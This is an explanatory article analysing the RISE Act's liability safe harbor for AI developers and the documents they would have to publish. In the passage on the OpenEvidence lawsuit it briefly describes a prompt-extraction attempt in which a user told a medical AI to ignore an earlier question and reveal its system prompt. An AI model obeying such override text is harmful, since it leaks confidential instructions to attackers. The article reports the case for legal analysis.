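# The RISE Act's transparency conditions: what AI developers would have to publish to gain protection from lawsuits

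## What the bill offers developers and what it asks in return

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025, or RISE Act, is a United States Senate bill that would protect companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) from some civil lawsuits if they publish certain documents about their products. The protection would apply only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the product in work for a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the bill as S. 2081 on June 12, 2025. It will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

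Civil liability is the legal responsibility to compensate someone for a harm, usually with money. Suppose a physician asks an AI product whether two drugs are safe together, the product wrongly answers that they are, and the patient has a stroke. The patient can sue the physician for malpractice, but must show that the physician fell short of the care the profession expects. The patient can also try to sue the company that makes the product, typically by arguing that the company was negligent (careless in designing, testing or warning) or that the product was defective. State law governs most of these claims. How well its older doctrines fit AI software is unsettled and may differ by state.

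A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from legal liability if it meets stated conditions. Under copyright law, for example, a website that hosts its users' uploads can avoid paying damages for their infringements if, among other things, it takes material down promptly after a valid complaint. Safe harbors are optional, so a company that dislikes the conditions can ignore them and defend itself in court without that protection.

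### The exchange

The RISE Act's safe harbor is in section 4(a). A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors that its product makes when a learned professional uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and maintain them afterwards:

- The **model card** is a public technical document describing the product's training data sources, evaluation, performance, intended uses, limits and risk mitigations.
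- The **model specification** is the set of developer's instructions that fix the product's intended behavior. It includes the system prompt, which is text that a model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see.

The developer must also give professionals clear guidance on the product's known limits, its failure modes (the recognizable ways it goes wrong) and its appropriate uses. It may redact some trade secrets from the model specification, and it has 30 days to update its documents after a new release or the discovery of a serious new problem.

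Under section 4(a), the patient's claim against a qualifying developer fails, however serious the injury. This immunity protects developers more than a cap on damages, which would still let the patient recover some money, or a presumption that the developer took care, which the patient could try to rebut. Most such claims arise under state law, so a federal immunity would be of little use unless it overrode that law, and section 4(d) does so expressly for developers that qualify. The override would displace only claims over errors in professional use, which makes it much narrower than the moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress was debating in the same weeks. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, covered the moratorium alongside the RISE Act.

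### Who and what the immunity covers

Three definitions in section 3 decide most of the bill's reach.

A *developer* is anyone who builds or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or sells it under their own brand. A single product can therefore have several developers, such as a laboratory that trains a language model, a start-up that adapts it for radiologists and a software vendor that puts its own name on the result. The bill has no rule for dividing the paperwork among them. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), a company's engineers would therefore have to confirm, before a system went live, that every upstream supplier had published its documents, or risk leaving their firm open to lawsuits.

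A *learned professional* must have specialized education or skill, hold a license or similar authorization from a federal or state authority, owe clients a duty of care under professional standards, and exercise independent judgment when using tools such as AI. The bill does not list professions, but Lummis's office gives physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors as examples. Most software engineers, journalists and management consultants don't qualify because they have no such license, so the bill would not protect a developer whose product misled them.

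The bill's test of independent judgment can be read in two ways, which could cause trouble in court. A doctor who pastes an AI product's answer into a patient's chart without reading it is arguably exercising no judgment. On that reading, the developer would lose its immunity in exactly the cases where over-reliance caused the harm, and injured patients would have a reason to argue that their own doctor had not exercised judgment. A court might instead take the phrase as a description of how the profession normally works, in which case one doctor's lapse would not affect the developer's immunity.

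An *error* is a false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm, or a failure to do what the product claims to do. Foreseeability therefore helps bring an output within the immunity, which is odd because the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case has to prove that the harm was foreseeable in order to win. The bill would protect a developer that could have foreseen the harm and carelessly failed to prevent it. If nobody could have foreseen the harm from a false output, the output may not be an error under the first part of the definition, but it would often still qualify under the second, which doesn't require foreseeability.

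The immunity also depends on how the professional used the product, regardless of who sues. If a structural engineer relies on an AI product while designing a bridge for a county, and the bridge collapses under a motorist, the immunity would appear to block the motorist's claim against the developer. The motorist was never the engineer's client, but the error arose in professional work for a client.

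### Where the immunity stops

Under section 4(b), a developer has no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct. The immunity does cover ordinary negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would. Recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless. To prove recklessness, an injured client would need evidence of what the developer knew, and much of that evidence is in the developer's own files.

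The bill also preserves state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, and claims over conduct outside professional use. If the patient in the earlier example had asked the same product the same question at home and received the same wrong answer, the developer could not have used the safe harbor, because no professional was using the product. A developer can also lose its immunity if it misses the update deadline and someone is harmed as a result.

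The bill does not protect professionals from lawsuits. VentureBeat gives the example of a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without vetting it, who would still be liable to the client.

### Lummis's reasons

In a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis's office argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that standards differ from state to state, which discourages investment in AI for professional work. Lummis denied that the bill grants blanket immunity and stressed that its publication requirement would let professionals make informed choices about their tools. Making the same point on X, she wrote that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows."

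The release cites no lawsuit or figure for lost investment to support its claim that liability is holding the industry back. The bill would remove only part of the patchwork of state laws. Developers that did not qualify would still face every state's law, and qualifying developers would still face it for any use outside the professions.

The release from Lummis's office describes duties that the bill does not impose. According to the release, the RISE Act clarifies that professionals must exercise due diligence, verify an AI system's outputs and stand behind their advice. No operative section contains such a duty, and the bill would leave malpractice law unchanged. The closest text is a finding in section 2 that professionals already have an obligation to understand the tools they use. Findings explain why Congress is acting, and a court may consult them when a law's wording is unclear,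 but they are not binding.

The bill's findings best explain why it makes publication a condition of immunity. One finding is that many AI systems operate with limited transparency about their capabilities, limitations and default instructions. This makes it hard for professionals to judge when to use a product, and hard for the legal system to allocate responsibility fairly after an error. Liability bills rarely mention default instructions, and their inclusion here explains why the bill covers system prompts as well as test results.

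Two other findings have little to do with malpractice. The first is that industry leaders have discussed artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which could "fundamentally reshape the society of the United States." The second is that systems that may affect the future of human civilization require a balance between incentives to innovate, robust transparency and a proper allocation of responsibility. None of the operative sections specifically addresses superintelligence. Some of this language may stem from how the bill was drafted. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said his team advised Lummis's office during drafting. The group tentatively endorsed the resulting bill.

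### Who should carry the risk

Critics and defenders of the bill disagree about whether publication is a fair exchange for immunity. Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objects that the bill shifts the risk onto professionals. Felix Shipkevich, an attorney, argues that developers cannot control every output of their systems and so should not be liable for every bad one.

The bill's wording supports Ekbia, perhaps more strongly than his argument requires. When two parties have both contributed to an injury, the one that pays can often recover a share from the other. Section 4(a) has no exception for such claims, so a doctor who lost a malpractice case over an AI error would probably have no recourse against a qualifying developer. A large hospital might negotiate a contractual promise to cover such losses, which a solo practitioner could not expect to get, but it is unclear whether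 the promise would be enforceable despite the immunity.

Clients may do worse than professionals under the bill. In the drug example, the patient's malpractice claim fails if the doctor took every reasonable precaution. If the developer met the bill's conditions and was merely careless, the patient's claim against the developer fails too, and the patient bears the whole loss.

Shipkevich is right that a language model can produce an answer that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed, and product liability law sometimes makes a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. His argument would support an immunity limited to such cases. But under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care is already not liable, and the bill also protects one that did not. Anyone defending that broader protection has to argue instead that proving reasonable care in court is slow and expensive,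 that juries judge with hindsight, and that a professional standing between the product and the client is well placed to catch mistakes. The last argument depends heavily on whether the published documents really help professionals catch those mistakes.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The RISE Act has not advanced in the Senate. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists its last action as the referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Lummis introduced it. *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' record of science legislation, shows no cosponsors from either party, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* shows no companion bill. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* reports that the bill was still in committee in July 2026, with no hearings or amendments on record.

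The bill will die if it has not passed by the time the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Someone other than Lummis would then have to reintroduce it under a new number. She announced in December 2025 that she would retire after one term (Roll Call, *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026*, 2025). Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the House, won the seat on November 3, 2026 (Associated Press, *Wyoming elects new U.S. senator, governor*).

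A new sponsor would have to address the bill's effective date of December 1, 2025, which has passed. The bill covers acts and omissions from that day on, so if Congress enacted it unchanged, the immunity would apply to conduct that had already happened and could defeat claims that injured people already had.

Two other measures have similar names, so it is safer to look up the bill's progress by number. The Respond, Innovate, Succeed, and Empower Act (S. 3589), also called the RISE Act, reached the Senate's legislative calendar in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. New York's RAISE Act is a state law on the safety of the largest AI models.

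The main federal proposals of 2026 do not appear to have taken up Lummis's exchange. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists twelve bipartisan bills that the draft incorporates, and S. 2081 is not among them. That alone proves little, because S. 2081 has a single sponsor, a Republican, and the list covers only bipartisan bills. But the only liability protection in the law firm's account is for sharing information about cyber threats. The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency reports or face civil penalties, and it would not give them immunity in return.

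Other proposals would increase developers' exposure. A Senate discussion draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were again seeking a duty of care, along with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, such as the motorist on the bridge, to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

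## What developers must publish before release

The RISE Act requires developers to publish the model card and model specification before deployment, but section 4(a)(2) does not require the guidance for professionals to be public and sets no date for it. A developer must publish the actual text of its hidden instructions, but it only has to describe its testing as well as other companies describe theirs.

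### The model card

The model card must cover six topics, from training data sources to risk mitigations. The bill's official text on the U.S. Congress website gives detail only on the mitigations, which include the developer's methods for detecting, evaluating, managing and guarding against errors.

The model card must describe where the training data came from, but the developer can keep the data itself private. The bill doesn't set how detailed the description must be, so it could range from "public web pages and licensed material" to a list of every publisher and court database used.

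The description must also follow industry standards and be done "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers." The requirement therefore depends on what other companies publish. If leading developers start reporting how often their products invent legal citations, a rival that omits the figure could lose its immunity even though the law hasn't changed. The requirement would also weaken if all developers published less.

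The bill does not define a peer. A court could compare a small company that sells a radiology tool with other radiology start-ups, with all makers of medical software, or with Google. It is also unclear whether a model card has to match those of all peers, including the most thorough, or only that of the least thorough. No agency approves cards in advance, so a developer would learn which reading applies only after someone had sued.

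The choice of peers would matter a great deal because companies differ widely in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each covering one kind of information, such as the size of the training data. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41.

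The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A client suing the maker of a legal or medical tool would presumably argue that these companies are the maker's peers, while the maker would instead point to Google, which scored 41, or OpenAI, which scored 35.

The average fell from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers made many indicators stricter and added companies that scored badly. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. A legal standard based on what other companies publish would probably have loosened over that year.

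Developers disclose least about their training data. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on the data's size, languages, subject matter, outside access or replicability, and only IBM named its licensed sources. If courts judge disclosure by industry practice, a model card with a sentence or two on data sources might be enough. The EU's AI Act could raise that standard, because it requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and an American court could treat those summaries as normal practice.

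Companies are more willing to publish evidence of what their models can do than of the risks they pose. Twelve of the 13 reported capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to more lawsuits. This is perhaps the best argument for the bill's offer of immunity in exchange for disclosure, since immunity would reduce that legal exposure. It would not eliminate it, because someone harmed while using the same product at home could still cite the model card in court.

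The bill also requires a card for the product, but many developers write one only for the underlying model. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with some independence. Only four agents had their own card, and the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

Where model cards exist, they often contain little of what a professional most needs. Researchers still cite a 2024 study of 32,111 cards by Liang and colleagues as evidence that developers neglect the sections on risks and limitations. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. As of January 2026, 498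 had some form of card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections frequently gave only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested for it or what failures the developer had seen.

Chae and colleagues found that popular models had no fuller documentation than obscure ones, and that documentation varied mainly by company. They measured its depth partly by counting safety-related keywords, a crude method, and their sample leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT.

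*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), a smaller but more detailed study, compared ten cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier research had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models then trending on Hugging Face. All ten had information on the quality of training or evaluation, but only six assessed the risks of using the model. Descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy were scarce. A doctor deciding whether to trust an answer about a rare disease would want to know whether the model is less accurate for rare diseases, which an excellent average score would not show.

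The bill's card would have to cover limitations, so it should be better than the worst of these. How much better again depends on the peers. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents the major laboratories' cards as a set of trading cards, which makes it easier to compare their safety evidence and find gaps in the reporting.

### The model specification

The model specification is the more unusual requirement. Section 3(7) defines it as developer-supplied text or other configuration instructions that establish the product's intended "base behavior, tone, constraints, or goals" and materially influence its outputs across users or sessions. The definition also names particular documents.

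To qualify for protection, a developer must publish its system prompt, apart from permitted trade-secret redactions. The bill mentions the prompt in both the general test and the list of documents. A reader who sees the phrase "model specification" in a summary of the bill might mistake it for a technical data sheet and assume that the prompt is optional.

The same clause covers any other text or images that the product receives and the end user cannot see. This would include descriptions of the tools that a model can use, or reminders that the software adds to a long conversation. Read literally, it would also include the passages that many products retrieve from a database and paste into the model's input. These passages change with every question, and in a hospital they might come from a patient's record, which should not be made public. A court would probably limit the clause to text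 that meets the general test, but the drafting doesn't make this clear.

The developer must also publish any constitution or similar guiding document that it uses in training or fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), even when one AI system trains another. A developer that uses no such document has nothing to publish under this requirement. The published text must be the one the developer used, so a separate statement of company values would not be enough.

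Last, the developer would have to publish its rater guidance, which is the instructions and scoring rubrics for the people who grade the model's answers. Developers often pay people to do this grading and then train the model to produce answers that score well. A lawyer might learn from the guidance, for example, that raters were told to score confident answers above hedged ones, which would make the product's confidence weak evidence that it is right.

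The wording on raters applies only if their feedback trains the product, so developers don't have to publish guidance for people who just test a finished model. It also seems to exclude instructions for people who write example answers, since they aren't rating anything. If an AI system does the grading, its rubric might count as a "guiding document" under the clause on constitutions.

Few large developers publish all of this today. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reported that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chat products, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their most advanced systems. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI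 let others download their models and write their own prompts, but did not disclose the prompts behind their own hosted services.

Even the two companies that published their prompts fell short of the bill's definition. Anthropic's prompts covered the Claude website and mobile apps but not its API, which other companies use to build on the model, and they left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. xAI started publishing its prompts after an unauthorized change in May 2025 made its chatbot, Grok, bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, and the software developer Simon Willison noted in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that the lines xAI blamed for them were missing from its published prompts.

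By April 2026, Willison considered Anthropic the only major laboratory that published its chat products' system prompts. Prompts for coding tools are easier to find. Willison quotes the instructions for OpenAI's Codex, and Mistral released the source code of its Vibe tool with the prompts in separate, readable files.

Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a similar ranking. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and assigned letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and Mistral the lowest, an F. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and no other company scored above a D+. According to the index, Anthropic publishes both its system prompts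 and its behavior specifications.

Those grades are a loose guide to which companies would satisfy the bill. Only two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern system prompts and behavior specifications. The rest cover matters such as incident reporting and positions on regulation, so a company can earn a respectable grade while keeping its system prompts secret.

Behavior specifications are more common than published prompts. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. In the transparency index, companies earned on average 67% of the points for disclosing how their models should behave, though only AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned all of them. One of those points was for disclosing the default system prompt in at least one distribution channel. A company could earn it by publishing the prompt for a consumer app, without publishing anything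 about the version it sells to hospitals.

Neither index measures rater guidance directly. The nearest indicator covers the instructions companies give to people who create training data. It is one of twelve indicators on how companies acquire data. OpenAI satisfied one of the twelve, and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Meta disclosed such instructions in 2024 but had stopped by 2025. To meet this part of the bill, most large developers would probably have to publish something they have never shown to outsiders in full.

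### Guidance for professionals

The guidance on known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses must be "clear and conspicuous." A developer could not defend vague guidance by showing that its competitors' guidance is just as vague, because this requirement includes no comparison with peers. That makes the clause useful when the model card falls short.

Useful guidance for a legal research tool might explain that its database omits unpublished opinions, that it sometimes cites overturned cases as good law, and that lawyers should not rely on it for filing deadlines. A banner saying that AI can make mistakes would be conspicuous, but it would not identify any failure mode.

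The clause has two weaknesses. It requires disclosure only of what is "known," so a developer that tests less has less to disclose, and only the peer standard for the model card gives it a reason to test more. Also, section 4(a) does not limit immunity to the domains of use that the guidance lists. A developer could warn doctors not to use its product for children's doses and might still be immune if a pediatrician used it that way and the answer was wrong.

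It is unclear whether busy professionals would read the guidance. The studies of model cards examined the documents, not their readers, so the evidence on clinicians is indirect. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews in 2023 and 2024 with 55 people in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden, including doctors, hospital managers, IT staff and vendors. The formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from one German site, and the other sites then checked it against their own data.

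The interviewees described hospitals that treated doctors' time as too scarce to spend on the early stages of developing and buying AI tools. Some blamed this for products that did not suit everyday work. One hospital's chief information officer said that physicians in particular skip the training needed to adapt a system to their own use. Doctors who skip training on a tool are unlikely to study a long technical document about it, though they might read a one-page warning.

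The hospital's IT and purchasing staff are more likely to read the documentation. But the bill requires the developer to provide it "to learned professionals," and it is unclear whether sending it to the purchasing department would count.

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users of AI systems, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts, the hidden instructions given to a model. But the survey covered end users in general, and wanting to see a prompt is very different from being able to judge, between two appointments, what it implies for a patient.

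### A legal research product with two developers

Suppose an AI lab trains a general language model and a software company builds a legal research tool on it. The software company writes a system prompt, connects the model to a database of court decisions, and pays lawyers to rate the answers, then fine-tunes the model on those ratings. An attorney relies on the tool for a brief. The tool produces a fake precedent, and the client loses and sues both the lab and the software company.

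Both companies are developers under the bill, but it does not define "artificial intelligence product," so the model and the tool could be one product or two. If they are two, the documents would divide roughly as follows.

| Document | Laboratory | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Data sources, tests and limits of the general model | Tests on legal tasks, intended uses and limits of the tool, and the sources of its fine-tuning data |
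| System prompt and hidden text | Anything the laboratory adds to requests sent through its API | The prompt for legal research, and possibly the court passages that the attorney doesn't see |
| Constitution | The principles used to train the model | None, unless its fine-tuning uses one |
| Rater guidance | Instructions for the people who rated the general model | Instructions for the lawyers who rated the tool's answers |
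| Guidance for professionals | Known weaknesses of the model in professional work | Known weaknesses of the tool in legal research |

Suppose the software company publishes everything in its column, but the laboratory keeps its constitution and rater guidance private. The bill has no rule on whether the software company would still be immune.

Under the bill's wording, a specification that omits the laboratory's constitution is arguably incomplete. The specification covers instructions supplied by "a developer," which need not be the one seeking immunity, and it includes any constitution used in training. The laboratory's constitution helped shape the tool's answers. VentureBeat assumes something like this reading when it warns that companies would have to check their suppliers' paperwork.

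The software company would reply that section 4(a) depends on what "the developer" releases, and that Congress can hardly have meant to punish it for withholding documents it never had. This seems the fairer reading, but it would let the attorney read the instructions the software company added and not the documents behind most of the model's training. Her client could still sue the laboratory, which would not qualify for immunity, but not the company that sold her the tool.

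A software company that is willing to publish its instructions may not know what they all are. In August 2025 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, although he hadn't supplied the date. He concluded that OpenAI was adding hidden text to the prompt. Another user extracted what looked like that text, which also set how wordy the answers should be. Willison could not confirm that it was genuine and found no official documentation of the hidden text, so a legal research company building on GPT-5 would have had nothing reliable to copy into its specification.

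If a court treated the model and the tool as one product, the laboratory would need to publish the legal research prompt, which its customer wrote and may prefer to keep secret.

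## Redactions, update deadlines and how protection is lost

Under the RISE Act, a developer that makes an improper redaction could lose its immunity from every claim, while one that misses the deadline for updates loses nothing unless the delay causes an injury.

### What a developer may redact

Section 4(a) allows redactions only in the model specification, not in the model card or the guidance for professionals. A developer that considers its training data sources secret can therefore only describe them in general terms and hope that other developers do the same.

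For each passage that it withholds from the specification, the developer must be able to show that:

1. publishing the passage would reveal a trade secret;
2. that secret is unrelated to the safety of the product; and
3. the developer provided a written justification at the same time as the redaction, identifying the basis for withholding the information as a trade secret.

A developer can redact an instruction that is embarrassing, or that a supplier asked to keep confidential, only if publishing it would reveal a trade secret.

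The second requirement is the hardest to apply because the bill doesn't define safety. Suppose a clinical tool's system prompt tells the model which medical guidelines to prefer when they conflict. The company may have spent months working out that ranking, and competitors would like to have it, but it also affects which dose a doctor sees. If safety includes the risk of harmful professional errors, the company must publish the ranking and could redact very little else from a medical prompt. If safety means only the prevention of extreme dangers, such as help building weapons, the ranking can stay secret. The bill's findings mention both professional errors and the future of human civilization, so they could support either reading. The broader one seems to fit better, since one of the bill's stated reasons for transparency is to help professionals judge when to use a product.

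The bill has no separate exception for security or dangerous information. A system prompt might list tricks that attackers use to get around the product's restrictions, so that the model can recognize them. Rater guidance might include sample answers about toxic chemicals, with notes on which details are too dangerous to give. These passages are plainly related to safety, so the developer couldn't redact them even if they were trade secrets. VentureBeat warns that published prompts and failure modes would give attackers "a richer target map." A developer with this kind of material would have to publish it, do without it, or give up the immunity.

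The bill also doesn't say who should receive the written justifications that a developer "furnishes". The same subsection requires the developer to release the specification "publicly", so the different wording may mean that a justification can stay private. VentureBeat expects companies to store their justifications for auditors to look up, but the bill doesn't provide for auditors, and nobody has to approve a justification before the developer relies on it. A cautious developer would publish each justification beside the redacted passage.

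Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team advised Lummis's office on the bill, thinks firms might use intellectual property as a reason to hide too much. He suggests making them explain why each redaction serves the public interest. The bill already requires an explanation for each redaction, but only of why the information is a trade secret. Kokotajlo's test would be stricter on ordinary commercial secrets, because hiding them mostly benefits the company. It could be more lenient on dangerous material, such as a list of working attacks, because the public benefits from keeping it secret.

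The bill implicitly deters over-redaction. If a redaction fails the test, the developer has arguably not published the specification that section 4(a) requires. It would then have no immunity, even for errors unrelated to the missing passage, and the bill gives it no grace period to restore the text. Its lawyers might well conclude that protecting a minor secret isn't worth that risk. But the people with a reason to challenge a redaction can't see the text it hides, so a developer might also bet that nobody would find out.

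### System prompts and training data as trade secrets

The bill doesn't define a trade secret, so a court would probably borrow the definition in existing federal law. That definition, in the U.S. Code (2021), covers almost any business or technical information, provided that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists actual secrecy as a third requirement.

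System prompts don't fit this definition neatly because users can often get a model to reveal them. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering (examining a product to work out how it functions) and doesn't protect information that competitors can easily obtain that way.

One company has tried to claim its prompt as a trade secret in court. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers doctors' medical questions, sued its rival Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway used a practitioner's stolen credentials to access the tool and then tried to trick it into revealing its system prompt. *Will AI Upend IP?* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) describes one alleged attempt, which asked about a drug's side effects, then told the model to ignore that question and asked for the prompt. Pathway argued that questioning the tool through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering,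 according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*.

Several law professors quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) had doubts about the claim. James Grimmelmann of Cornell called system prompts "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model." Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers argued that a company shouldn't be able to release an AI product to the public, forbid reverse engineering in its terms, and then call the product's contents secret. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara was more open to such claims. He expected a court to eventually find that a developer had done enough to protect its model, even though someone clever could still get around the defenses.

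OpenEvidence's complaint described the prompt as the "constitutional framework" of a language model, with rules for how the model responds to users. That description would help show that the prompt was valuable, but it would hurt the company under the RISE Act, because the company could hardly argue that the rules governing a medical tool's answers are unrelated to safety.

The case ended without a ruling on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case. But 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, reports that it later abandoned its trade-secret claim there too and relied on others, such as computer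 fraud and breach of contract. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, covered the settlement in October 2026.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Like the RISE Act's model card, the summary has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract.

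xAI had acknowledged that many AI developers use overlapping datasets. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law remains in effect.

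If courts demanded the same precision under the RISE Act, a justification such as "proprietary prompt design" would probably fail. A stronger one might identify the secret without revealing it, by explaining that the redacted passage contains a method for ranking medical guidelines, that the company developed the method through its own testing, and that only a small team has access to it.

Being unable to redact the model card may matter less than developers fear. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that specific instructions, like a recipe, are easier to claim as trade secrets than general descriptions. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. The RISE Act's peer standard could require more detail if competitors provide it. Even so, a developer would struggle to argue that the bill takes its property,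 because a company that refuses to publish loses only the offer of immunity.

### When a late update ends the immunity

A developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version of the product or discovering a "new and material failure mode."

Under Section 4(c) of the official text from U.S. Congress, a developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if that failure also "proximately causes" a harm after the deadline. VentureBeat's summary, "Miss the deadline—or act recklessly—and the shield disappears," leaves out this condition. Proximate cause is the legal test for whether conduct is connected closely enough to a harm to make someone responsible for it. A plaintiff generally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the conduct and was a foreseeable kind of result.

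Suppose a company makes a clinical tool that suggests drug doses. On April 10 it discovers that the tool recommends too much of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys. The update is due on May 10, but the company publishes nothing until June. It meets every other condition and is not reckless.

| Injury | Connection to the missed update | Immunity under section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| April 20: a patient with weak kidneys bleeds after an excessive dose | None, because the update was not yet due | Kept |
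| May 20: another patient bleeds for the same reason, and a warning would have led the doctor to lower the dose | The missing warning caused the harm | Lost |
| May 20: a patient has an allergic reaction because the tool overlooked an allergy in the medical record | None, because the error was unrelated | Kept |

The second patient would have to prove that the warning would have made a difference. If the doctor admits never reading the tool's documentation, the company can argue that an update would have changed nothing and keep its immunity. Goerss and colleagues' hospital interviews suggest that this could happen often. Some state courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but it is unclear whether they could apply that presumption here.

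The second patient's injury might help the patient with the allergic reaction overcome the company's immunity. Section 4(c) refers to "a harm," which need not be the one in the lawsuit, and removes the immunity "relating to an artificial intelligence product." On a literal reading, one injury from the missing warning could end the company's protection for the whole product. A court would more likely remove immunity only for claims over harm caused by the late update, but the wording doesn't require this.

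The company's protection for the April 20 injury is also less secure than it appears in the table. If the company knew that the error could kill and kept supplying the tool without warning anyone, the patient could argue that it was reckless. Section 4(c) does not suspend the bill's exception for recklessness during the 30 days.

A drafting mistake could help the same patient. Section 4(c) sets a deadline for updating the model card, the model specification and the "documentation" described in subsection (a)(1), but (a)(1) describes only the card and the specification. The documentation for professionals is in (a)(2). A court would probably apply the deadline to all three anyway. If it followed the cross-reference exactly, the company would not get 30 days to update its guidance for professionals. Because that guidance must describe "known" failure modes, the company would arguably have stopped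 meeting the condition on April 10.

Section 4(a) creates a similar tension because it requires a developer to publish the card and specification and "continuously" maintain them. A developer that leaves a known failure mode out of its card for 40 days is arguably not maintaining it continuously. If that alone ended the immunity, VentureBeat's summary would be right, and the company would have no protection against the allergy claim. But section 4(c) would then have almost no purpose, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. More likely, section 4(a) requires developers to keep the documents available, and section 4(c) governs how quickly they must revise them.

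### Whether 30 days is too long

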